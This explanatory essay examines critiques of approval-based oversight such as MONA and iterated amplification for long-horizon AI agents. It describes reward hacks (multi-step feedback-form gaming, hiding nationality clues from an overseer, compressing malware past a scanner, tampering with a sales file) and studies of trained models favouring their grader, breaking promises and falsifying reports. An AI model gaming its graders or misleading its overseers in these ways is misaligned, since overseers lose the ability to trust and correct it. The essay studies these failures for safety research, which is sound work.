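# Critiques of Approval-Based Oversight for Long-Horizon Agents

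## What is approval-based oversight, and what is it meant to prevent?

Approval-based oversight trains AI agents by having an overseer (a person, a model, or a person working with models) score each step by how good it looks for the future, before anyone has seen what it leads to. Training then makes each step more or less likely based on its own score. The more common approach is to let the agent finish its task, measure the result, and reinforce the steps that came before a good result. Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) set out the idea, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turned it into a training method and tested it. Approval-based oversight is meant to keep agents from learning long plans that score well but that their designers would reject if they understood them.

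### Rewards, returns and foresight

Suppose a language model agent with an email account and a company card has to organise a two-day workshop. It acts in steps, each ending when the agent receives a response or a reward that it could use in choosing what to do next. Writing to a hotel, paying a deposit and drafting the participants' feedback form are each a step. The state is what the agent has available to it at a given moment, here the inbox, the budget and the calendar. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

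Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by means of rewards, which are numbers that tell the training process how well a step went. In a long task most of the reward comes late. The deposit costs money today and pays off weeks afterwards. Training therefore works with the return, the sum of present and future rewards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay:

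G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9, paying the deposit gives a reward of −1, and holding the workshop in a good hotel three steps later gives a reward of 10. The return from paying is −1 + 0.729 × 10 = 6.29. If the agent doesn't pay, the hotel fills up and the workshop takes place in a worse room for a reward of only 2, so the return is 0.729 × 2, or about 1.46.

These numbers are values of the Q-function. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) defines Q(s, a) as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. For the workshop agent, Q is 6.29 for paying and 1.46 for waiting, assuming it acts sensibly afterward in both cases. Because Q-values already account for expected future rewards, an agent that had the Q-function of the best possible policy would need no further planning. It could take the action with the highest value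 at every step, as *Reward Machines* (2020) notes.

The dispute over approval is about how the agent acquires that foresight. With an outcome-based reward, the agent learns it from experience. It organises many workshops, good results raise the estimated value of the steps that preceded them, and over time this raises the value of steps as early as paying the deposit. Nobody has to know why the deposit helped. With approval, the overseer reads the proposal to pay, considers how quickly hotels fill up at that time of year, and scores the step accordingly. How the workshop actually went does not affect the score. In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the first route "foresight-via-optimization" and the second "foresight-via-reward".

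### Reward hacks in one step and in several

Results are easy to use and often informative, but approval-based oversight gives them up because a reward is only a measure of what the designer wants, and that measure can be inaccurate. A reward hack is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacks into two kinds, and most of their argument depends on this distinction.

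In a single-step reward hack, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. For example, the workshop agent might send its overseer a warm, confident progress report while two sessions are booked in the same room at the same time. If the overseer judges reports by their tone, the report scores well. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they already believe, is a familiar case.

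In a multi-step reward hack, the agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, if the final reward is the average mark on a feedback form that the agent drafts, it could write a short form about the friendliness of the staff and the quality of the coffee, then book a cheap hall with terrible acoustics and spend the savings on coffee. Each step looks acceptable on its own, since the form contains nothing false or improper and a cheap hall is a reasonable choice on a tight budget, but together they produce an excellent mark for a bad workshop. One environment in which the DeepMind group tested MONA has much the same structure, with a coding agent writing the tests that will later grade its own program.

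Hacks of this second kind are harder to catch. There are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, as the feedback form does. A long plan can also lead into situations that no human has seen before. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. Baffling strategies do no harm in Go, because the reward is for winning and that is exactly what the designers want. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer can't reliably tell which. Designers usually patch the reward when somebody notices bad behaviour, but this doesn't help with exploits that go unnoticed.

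### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Christiano introduced the idea through an example with a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent that chooses this way is approval-directed, whereas a goal-directed agent picks whatever it expects to bring about some outcome. A later post, *Abstract approval-direction*, states the proposal as a formula in which the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would, upon reflection, consider *a* to be a good action.

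Because Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, the scheme is more than a slow way for him to do the work himself. He can oversee many Arthurs at once, and the imagined Hugh can use assistants and powerful computers and spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second. Christiano also allowed him the benefit of hindsight, which MONA later ruled out. Christiano acknowledged that the quality of the decisions is limited by "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when Hugh is wrong.

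The 2014 proposal was a rule for making decisions, and it left largely open how to train a system to follow it. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Ought, which was then developing an AI research assistant, framed the issue as a choice between two ways of building machine learning systems. An outcome-based system learns end to end from its final results, while a process-based system consists of steps that people can understand and supervise directly. For example, an outcome-based business adviser would learn from profits, while a process-based one would learn to imitate decisions that looked good to a careful human at the time. Ought's analogy for the process-based approach was the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers had no record of similar launches to rely on, but they expected it to work because they understood the plan and the parts. Ought preferred process-based systems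 for two reasons. Tasks such as long-range forecasting or policy provide hardly any outcomes to learn from, and where outcomes do exist, a capable system will eventually find ways to game the measure.

Holden Karnofsky proposed a simpler version later the same year in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). He suggested giving an AI system tasks of the form "Produce a plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans" and rewarding the plan for looking good and making sense, regardless of what happens when someone carries it out. The system can then raise its reward only by influencing a human who reads a plan, so it gains nothing from interfering with the wider world in ways nobody notices.

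Ought and Karnofsky used similar words for rather different things. After a long exchange with Karnofsky, Steven Byrnes (2023) reconstructed his procedure as a loop in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*. The system thinks for a while, cut off from the internet and from people, and then proposes a step. Occasionally an auditor judges the proposal before it is carried out, and the resulting update affects only the thinking that went into that step. The system then carries out the step and the loop starts again. Ought's scheme seems to depend on keeping each piece of hidden computation small, whereas Karnofsky's allows the system to brainstorm for five hours in ways no human could follow, provided that no training signal passes back through a period when it acted on the world.

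MONA is this second idea under a new name. A co-author confirmed this in the comments on the group's post and traced the idea to Christiano, partly through Jonathan Uesato, whom Ought had also credited. The MONA paper added a formal statement and experiments with language models and in a small gridworld, a board on which an agent pushes boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) rebuilt the gridworld to test overseers that learn from data what to approve.

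The term "process supervision", familiar from work on mathematics, covers methods with quite different incentives. Designers choose what the overseer scores and, separately, how far back a score can affect the training of earlier steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on human labels of individual reasoning steps. Their reinforcement learning procedure sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there. It treated each step as a separate episode, so later scores could not count toward earlier steps.

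Other systems score each step and then add up the scores, so a step gets credit for every well-rated step that follows it. This gives the agent a reason to take steps that lead to high scores later. *Stop Summation* (2025) documents a model trained this way that learned to produce "thinking" steps, which the reward model rated highly, without ever solving the problem. Step-level feedback alone therefore does not prevent multi-step hacking. In their main comparison, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods identical feedback and varied only whether earlier steps got credit for later rewards.

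### The MONA objective and what it removes

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent learns to choose, in state sᵢ, the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected discounted sum of all later rewards.

Myopic, or short-sighted, optimization deletes the second term, which amounts to setting γ to zero. By itself this would make the workshop agent useless. Paying the deposit has a reward of −1 and doing nothing has a reward of 0, so the agent would never pay for anything. MONA fills the gap with approval. The agent learns to choose the action that maximises

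rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If the overseer gives the deposit 7 and waiting 1, the totals are 6 and 1, and the agent pays. It behaves as though it were planning ahead, but the planning is the overseer's.

In the feedback form example, suppose the soft form leads to a final mark of 9 two steps later, and a thorough form to a mark of 7. With γ at 0.9, an ordinary agent compares 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 with 0.81 × 7 = 5.67 and learns to write the soft form. Under MONA, the overseer reads the two drafts and scores them. If both get a 6, nothing in training favours the soft one. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as they don't think the soft form is better. An overseer who likes short forms might still give the soft one a higher score, and the agent would then learn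 the hack because of a mistaken score on a single step.

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. When a MONA agent takes action aᵢ, it has a control incentive over the current state sᵢ and the two scores for the current step, but not over later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has control incentives over those as well, up to the end of the task.

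The short proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which the quantities that count towards the agent's objective are marked. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that an agent has a control incentive over a quantity exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something that counts. For an ordinary agent, every later reward rⱼ counts, and the path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ always exists, where sᵢ is the state just downstream of the action aᵢ. For a MONA agent, only the two present scores count. Its action still affects the future, but none of the arrows into the future lead to anything that counts.

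A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself. As the paper acknowledges, it gains by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a trained model may have goals that its training never rewarded, which could come from earlier training or from the way the model generalises. The authors' post describes an agent that reasons about its own aims and picks a single step that commits its future selves to them. The training doesn't encourage this, but it doesn't rule it out. The method also doesn't exclude a hack whose every step happens to look best to the overseer, although the authors think an agent is much less likely to stumble on one by accident than to find one by optimizing for it.

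Byrnes draws the boundary in a way that I think most participants in this debate could accept.

A system may take a small, problematic action that nobody notices, do better at its task as a result, and so learn to do more of the same with growing skill. Byrnes agrees that approval-based training deals with this kind of failure, but doubts that it helps with another kind, in which a system that never took such actions in training turns against its operators once it has the chance.

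### The case for approval

The proponents' case rests on two assumptions, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge as assumptions. One is that a single action is easier to judge than a long course of action. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with sensors or mislead its evaluators. It also starts from a situation the overseer can examine, whereas the early steps of a long plan can lead to unfamiliar situations.

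The other assumption is that single-step hacks do less harm. Designers choose the size of a step and can keep it small enough to limit the damage it can do. Rewarding an agent for distant results also strengthens its incentive to acquire money, access or influence, since these help with almost any long-term objective. An agent that exploits a flaw in the scoring of one step is more likely to do something useless. Both assumptions are plausible for an agent that sends emails and books hotels, but less so for a very capable one. The paper concedes that nobody knows how small a step would have to be for a strongly superhuman system.

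The remaining argument, which depends less on the size of the step, is that training never rewards the agent for the success of a plan that nobody foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending out malicious software, while a scanner checks its outgoing code. Ordinary reinforcement learning against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression would have to look like an improvement to the overseer before training reinforced it, and this protection holds even if the overseer has never thought about compression. Most other methods are meant to widen the range of behaviour that humans can evaluate, whereas MONA is meant to remove the agent's reason for leaving that range. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will also miss excellent plans that no human would have recognised, and in 2025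 they advised against using it on the systems of the day, whose hacks people could still detect and patch.

Critics object that approval-based oversight only moves the alignment problem to the overseer, whose judgement must now do everything the reward used to do. They also object that an overseer cannot supervise a plan it does not understand, whether the plan is good or bad. Finally, they argue that once approval predicts results accurately, or once developers retrain it on results, it rewards the same behaviour as the outcome-based training it was meant to replace.

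## Does approval only move the alignment problem into the overseer?

The charge that approval merely relocates the alignment problem has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training reinforces the actions that the overseer rates highly, whether or not those actions are good.
2. High ratings go to good actions only if the overseer has sound values, can tell which actions serve them, and resists manipulation by the agent.
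3. As agents improve, they become able to propose actions whose faults the present overseer would miss, and to defend them with arguments that the present overseer could not see through.
4. An approval-trained agent therefore stays safe only if its overseer keeps sound values, good judgement and resistance to manipulation as the agent grows more capable.

To meet this condition for a superhuman agent, an overseer would have to be well-meaning and roughly superhuman itself, so it would already be the aligned system the developers set out to build.

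Proponents accept most of this. MONA's theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to influence its approval. This matters little for the workshop agent, because its overseer is an ordinary person who knows what a good workshop is and has booked hotels before. It becomes a problem when the agent negotiates a thousand contracts at once or designs a clinical trial, because a human overseer still has the right values but can't follow the work. A machine overseer might follow it, but then somebody has to vouch for the machine's values. Outcome-based training has a similar problem, since whoever designs the reward has to get it right in advance. The relocation argument therefore shows that approval is an incomplete solution, but not that it is worse than outcome-based training.

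### Iterated amplification

Christiano's answer is to give each agent its own overseer, rather than look for one good enough for every agent. Each overseer needs to be only somewhat more capable than its agent, and the previous agent can help to supply it. He calls this scheme iterated amplification.

Suppose a person, H, starts with a weak assistant, A₀, that can summarise a contract or look up a price, and whose work H can check in full. H handles harder questions by splitting them up. To decide whether the workshop agent should sign with a hotel, H has one copy of A₀ list the cancellation terms, another compare the price with other hotels nearby, and several more read reviews for complaints about the meeting rooms. H then combines their answers. This process is the amplification step. H and the copies are slow and expensive, but together they judge better than H or the copies would alone.

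In the next step, distillation, developers train a new assistant, A₁, on the judgement of the combined system, either by having it imitate that system or by having the system approve its actions. A₁ now does quickly most of what H and the copies did slowly. H then works with copies of A₁, which can handle bigger pieces, and the cycle repeats:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

The case for safety has the form of a mathematical induction. H can check A₀ directly. If Aₙ is trying to help, then H and copies of Aₙ make up a well-meaning overseer more capable than Aₙ. If that overseer can also catch whatever goes wrong in training, then Aₙ₊₁ will be trying to help too.

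A modest lead is enough because the overseer rates actions as they come up and never has to state a goal that stays correct in every future situation. If A₁ learns to haggle so hard that hotels stop answering, the overseer can notice and lower the ratings before the habit spreads. As early as 2014, Christiano expected overseer and agent to grow in parallel, as long as each overseer approves of its successor and can recognise an improvement. In the discussion of *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a 2018 critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano added that even if amplification fails, developers can train each system under a slightly weaker predecessor, so the overseer need never be far behind.

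Distillation is the weak point of the induction. An overseer that performs well on average may still miss a rare situation in which the new agent behaves badly. Christiano proposes having the overseer search for such situations repeatedly throughout training. If each search has a one-in-ten chance of missing an existing flaw, three independent searches have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all missing it. This calculation doesn't hold if the searches miss the flaw for the same reason, and training against an overseer would tend to leave in place the flaws that the overseer is prone to miss.

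The scheme also came up in the debate about MONA. In the comments on *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, one reader asked whether an agent trained this way wouldn't learn to hack its judges, and whether the judges could be copies of the agent with more time to think, so that they would improve along with it. One reply endorsed the idea unless the copies might collude.

### Aligned parts and misaligned wholes

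Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent his critique to Christiano and published it with Christiano's replies inserted. He first argues that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, using John Searle's Chinese room as an analogy. A man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. The man can't use the room to order the food he likes because he doesn't understand its answers. Similarly, a thousand decent people who each carry out one small step of a computation can't steer the result towards good ends if none of them understands it.

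Yudkowsky's test case is a team whose members each work for a single day. They start knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He suspects that it could do so only by running an intelligent program that no member understands, and the members' good intentions would then not control what the program does.

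Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, and that his case had never rested on good parts adding up to a good whole. He wants to build weak agents that contain no such pressure, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. Yudkowsky doubts that this can be done without losing the capability that makes the combination worth having. Christiano traced this disagreement to whether people can split hard thinking into pieces that somebody understands, which he hoped to settle by experiment.

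In the comments below the exchange, he asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist thinking for a year. The sceptic thought they probably could, but that scientists with ten minutes each could not, because they would have no time to absorb what the others had learned. The two agreed more on the principle of dividing up the work than on how small the pieces could be.

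Yudkowsky's other main objection is that distillation by ordinary training doesn't ensure that the resulting system is as trustworthy as the person it imitates. He sees real promise in training AI systems to imitate good people exactly, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. But a developer who tests whether a program solves Rubik's cubes doesn't learn whether it also does something else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would not write such a program, but an imitation that merely looks right to a human examiner might, because the examiner can't rule out behavior that humans can't detect.

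Exact imitation is also harder than it sounds. Building a Go program that beats a historical master is easier than building one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from the master's. A system that could copy people perfectly would have to be extremely capable, and developers would need to trust it before the scheme began.

Yudkowsky asks how quickly safety degrades when iterated amplification makes imperfect copies of systems that are themselves assembled from imperfect copies. He wants grounds for believing that the goodness of the original people survives. If each round preserved 99% of what made the overseer trustworthy and nobody repaired the loss, about 60% would remain after fifty rounds. Real distortions may not multiply this way, and the overseer is meant to repair them, but it would be doing so while carrying the distortions from earlier rounds.

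Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible but said his approach doesn't depend on it. He distinguishes an agent that is bad at its job from one that is pursuing a different goal. He expects distilled agents to make plenty of mistakes, and wants to keep their incompetence from turning into hostility. He relies on two further techniques to do this. One is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer gets access to the weaker agent's internal computation, for instance through a second model that shares the agent's weights and explains the agent's actions. The other is a set of methods for finding or excluding an agent's worst behaviour. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

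Yudkowsky concluded that the proposal can't produce an aligned and powerful AI unless its builders already have an aligned superintelligence. This is the strongest form of the relocation argument. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were legitimate but thought rival approaches would face most of them too. I read the exchange as narrowing the relocation argument, because the proposal no longer needs a single overseer of unlimited wisdom. It does need informed oversight at every round, which Christiano himself called a hard problem.

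### When the overseer delegates

An overseer can also get stronger by more ordinary means. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could open a prediction market on how useful a proposed action will be, or commission a research team to study it. The overseer would then draw on far more knowledge than one person has, and could reward plans it would never have understood alone.

Approval-based oversight creates what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on somebody who knows more and has different interests, and so can't be sure of getting what they want. In one of the MONA test environments, a language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. The data are rigged so that nationality perfectly predicts the correct answer, which means the model can do well by hiding clues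 to nationality in the text it rewrites.

Now suppose a prediction market supplies the approval for the summary. A trader who spots the hidden clue sees that the model is about to score well, and buys. The price rises, the overseer passes it on as high approval, and training reinforces the trick the exercise was meant to prevent. No trader has lied, but they earn money by forecasting the reward and have no financial incentive to mention that the overseer wouldn't like how the model was getting it. One of the method's authors has accepted that, with a market as overseer, it is no longer accurate to say that individual humans understand the agent's strategy.

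Competition is the usual remedy for an untrustworthy delegate. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* discusses agents' rents, which are what agents gain at the principal's expense because they are hard to monitor. A principal who can auction the job among several otherwise identical agents can pick the one with the smallest incentive problem. Since AI systems are easy to copy, competition among them could be stronger than among human workers. This would help against a research team that inflates its bill or slants its findings, but not in the loan market, where every trader profits from the same omission. Stronger competition there would only make the price reflect the hidden clue sooner.

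The overseer could instead get the information that the market left out by rewarding anyone who can show that a highly rated action is a hack. But the overseer must still recognise a hack once someone points it out, so some of the judgement always remains with the overseer. Experiments on debate and other forms of AI assistance test how much such help improves human judgement in practice.

### Agents that aim at the rating

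Alex Turner (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, objects to the agent's goal rather than the overseer's quality. He contrasts an agent that values diamonds with one that tries to maximise the output of a grader that values diamonds. The second agent's designers must make the grader robust against every misleading input the agent might come up with, a problem he considers ridiculously hard and unnecessary.

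Turner illustrates this with a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares only about her judgement, fooling her is as good to him as studying, so he has a reason to look for ways to do it. If he cares about the work itself, he might still fool her by accident, but he wouldn't try to.

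A smarter grader doesn't remove the conflict, because the agent is still searching for the grader's errors. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the grader were reasonably smarter. He grants that approval-directed agents search a smaller space than planners do. With ten options at each of twenty steps, a planner has 10²⁰ possible plans, while an agent choosing one action considers ten options. But if a single action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find some actions that exploit its overseer.

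*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly argues that helper models, the AI systems developers use to train or check other AI systems, are more likely to be exploited when they directly supply the signal that the main system is trained to increase. An interpretability tool that looks for hidden goals is safer because its output has little to do with the main system's training. By this standard, an approving overseer is in the most exposed position, although the paper allows that iterated amplification might control the optimization pressure in a way that avoids adversarial inputs.

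Rohin Shah, a senior author of the MONA paper, gave Turner the most developed reply. He argued that every proposal uses information from humans to select what an AI system does, and that every proposal fails if the selection is slightly off. For example, a mother who wants her son to value hard work may end up with a son who values difficulty, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Shah also argued that the grader doesn't have to be perfect, only robust enough that the particular agent it grades can't exploit its errors. The two ended up disagreeing mostly about degree. Shah thought both kinds of agent would be hard to get right, while Turner thought an agent with its own values would be considerably easier.

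A narrower answer came up in the MONA discussion, where one reply to the question about hacked judges pointed out that an agent could win a person's undeserved approval more easily for the result of a weeks-long project than for a single step. Christiano's original proposal went further by applying approval to the agent's thinking. An agent that chose its internal steps according to what Hugh would approve of wouldn't search for mistakes in Hugh's ratings, since Hugh wouldn't approve of the search. This is a good answer to Turner if such an agent can be built, but Hugh would have to rate steps of computation, and he may be even easier to mislead about those.

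Turner's objection applies only to agents that want high ratings. Ratings change an agent during training, but the agent may come to care about the work, the ratings or something else. Turner expected that methods such as iterated amplification would not produce agents that pursue the grader's output. Researchers can measure whether trained models do pursue it.

### Do trained models side with their grader?

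Reward-seeking is hard to measure because an agent trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to do the job whenever the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They called a model reward-seeking to the degree that this change alters its behaviour.

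They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a world in which the grader rewards some feature *f* of computer code while another party, for instance OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The documents never described what AI models do, so the models had no behaviour to copy. If R stands for how often a copy's code shows *f*, the measure is

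gap = R(grader wants *f*, leadership wants not-*f*) − R(grader wants not-*f*, leadership wants *f*).

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference over the users'. The test gives them opposing preferences because a model that learns only that the grader likes *f* might infer that users like it too. The features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or leadership). The measure identified the right party every time on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader.

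The team then applied the method to four checkpoints saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was steep on some tasks and uncertain on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

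Another test involved honesty rather than taste. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but the job turned out to require it.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
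| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so telling it that the grader wanted results changed little. Telling it that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise nine times out of ten. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

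Training on reward hacks had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to exploit their tests. On one coding feature, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's post on the study, this matches Redwood's impression that the Kimi model had absorbed hacking less deeply.

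Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other groups. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that training against scheming generalized less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. Some of the model's success in training therefore seems to have depended on that representation.

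This counts against Turner's hope that grader-pleasing agents won't arise, at least for long reinforcement learning runs on tasks with automatic scoring. It is weaker evidence about approval, because the o3 run rewarded outcomes and none of the models in the study had been trained on an overseer's step-by-step judgement. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow because following the grader increases reward under almost any reward function, and that reasoning applies to approval too. MONA gives an agent no credit for later scores, which should weaken any habit of arranging future ratings. But it still reinforces the present action for pleasing the overseer, so I expect some grader-following to survive.

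If it does, the promise-breaking figures show what the relocation argument means in practice. The same late checkpoint was mostly honest or mostly dishonest depending on what it believed its grader wanted. With an honest overseer, this is nearly the behaviour Christiano asked for, since Arthur was supposed to do what Hugh would rate highly. But the model's honesty depends on the overseer's, and may disappear when the model concludes that nobody is rating it.

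### When moving a problem is progress

Moving a problem can be worthwhile. Encryption replaces the task of guarding a large archive with the task of guarding a short key. The key is easier to guard, and an owner who suspects a leak can change it, but a thief who gets the key can read the whole archive. The case for approval therefore depends on whether judging steps is easier than specifying outcomes, whether the overseer's errors do less damage, and whether anyone can correct them in time.

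Approval makes the task easier as long as people can judge the steps. The workshop agent's overseer can spot a thin feedback form much more easily than anyone could write down a measure of a good workshop. When people can't judge the steps, whether approval still helps depends on informed oversight and on how finely hard thinking can be divided, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had a way to settle those questions in 2018. Proponents also argue that a mistaken approval is usually less dangerous than a mistaken outcome reward, but a single overseer who rates every step will repeat the same mistake at every step.

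The designs differ most in how they correct errors. Iterated amplification puts a person in each round who can lower a rating or refuse to continue, while a prediction market passes its error straight into training unless the overseer examines how the market reached its price. Even a visible correction may be shallow. A developer who penalises a model for breaking promises may teach it only that this grader dislikes broken promises. To find out, the developer would have to test the model under a different grader, or with no apparent grader.

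## If approval predicts long-term value accurately, does it differ from rewarding outcomes?

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised an objection to approval-based training that applies even if the overseer never makes mistakes and cannot be fooled. He argued that if approval correctly reflects the long-term value of each action, training on it favours the same behaviour as ordinary reinforcement learning. And for any approval signal, accurate or not, some reward would make ordinary training favour the same actions. Farquhar and colleagues cite him as questioning the value of myopic optimization. Nobody in the debate disputes the mathematics, which takes a few lines, but they disagree about what follows from it.

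### From rewards to approval

Take a task with reward R, and let Q\*(s, a) be its optimal Q-function, the one that belongs to the best possible policy. If s′ is the state that the action leads to, then

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation. It splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the discounted value of the best next action. If the task ends at s′, the second term is zero. If the transition to s′ is random, the right-hand side is an average over the possible next states.

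Suppose an overseer knows Q\* and uses it as the approval score, so that M(s, a) = Q\*(s, a). Myopic training reinforces the action with the highest M in each state. Because M equals Q\*, this is the action the best policy takes, so rewarding approval and rewarding outcomes favour the same policy.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this result themselves. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, adding the immediate reward gives Q\*, so the myopic agent behaves optimally. They find this reassuring because it means that MONA could in principle master any task if the approval were good enough. Ngo sees the same result as a warning, since whatever is wrong with the best policy for R is also wrong with the policy learned from approval.

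He made the same point about how agents think. An ordinary agent benefits from planning how to reach rewarding states, and so does an agent scored on Q\*, because that planning is how it finds the action with the highest score. Developers therefore have little reason to expect that withholding credit for later rewards will produce an agent that doesn't think ahead. Rohin Shah, who defended approval in the discussion that followed, agreed with this part.

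### From approval back to rewards

The converse starts from any approval function M that assigns a number to every action in every state. To find a reward that has M as its optimal Q-function, put M in place of Q\* in the Bellman equation:

M(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

Then solve for R:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

Substituting this R into the right-hand side of the line above it confirms the result, because the two terms with γ cancel and leave M(s, a). They cancel for every s′, so the result also holds when transitions are random. When γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, the Bellman equation for a given reward has exactly one solution. M solves it for R, so M is the optimal Q-function of R, and ordinary training on R favours the action with the highest M in every state.

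The conversion takes the overseer's full score for an action and subtracts the reward the agent can still get afterward, which leaves the reward for that step alone.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same rearrangement works for language models. The state is all the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of one. The paper uses a softened maximum, because a model samples its tokens instead of always taking the top one, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference model. It proves that, under mild assumptions, reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. The raw scores any language model gives to possible next tokens are therefore the optimal Q-function for some reward.

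Li and colleagues have since used the conversion to recover a reward from the token scores of an ordinarily trained model, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Their method assumes that the model learned from text by near-expert writers.

### Deliver now or set up

A small example shows both directions at work. An agent has to produce a sales forecast. In state A it can deliver what it has now, which earns 5 and ends the task, or set up a better data source, which earns 0 and leads to state B. In B it can do the work properly, which earns 10 and ends the task. With γ at 0.9, an overseer who predicts long-term value accurately gives these approvals:

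M(B, work) = 10

M(A, set up) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

M(A, deliver now) = 5

The myopic agent compares 9 with 5 and sets up. An ordinary agent trained on the rewards works out the same 9 for itself and does likewise. The conversion then recovers the original rewards:

R(B, work) = 10 − 0 = 10

R(A, set up) = 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0

R(A, deliver now) = 5 − 0 = 5

In B, the agent could instead tamper with the file of past sales used to check the forecast. Tampering would produce a measured result of 100 but be worth 0 to everyone. "Accurate" approval could then mean that the overseer correctly predicts either the measurement or the worth.

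| Action | Approval accurate about the measurement | Converted reward | Approval accurate about the worth | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deliver now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A: set up | 90 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B: work | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: tamper | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

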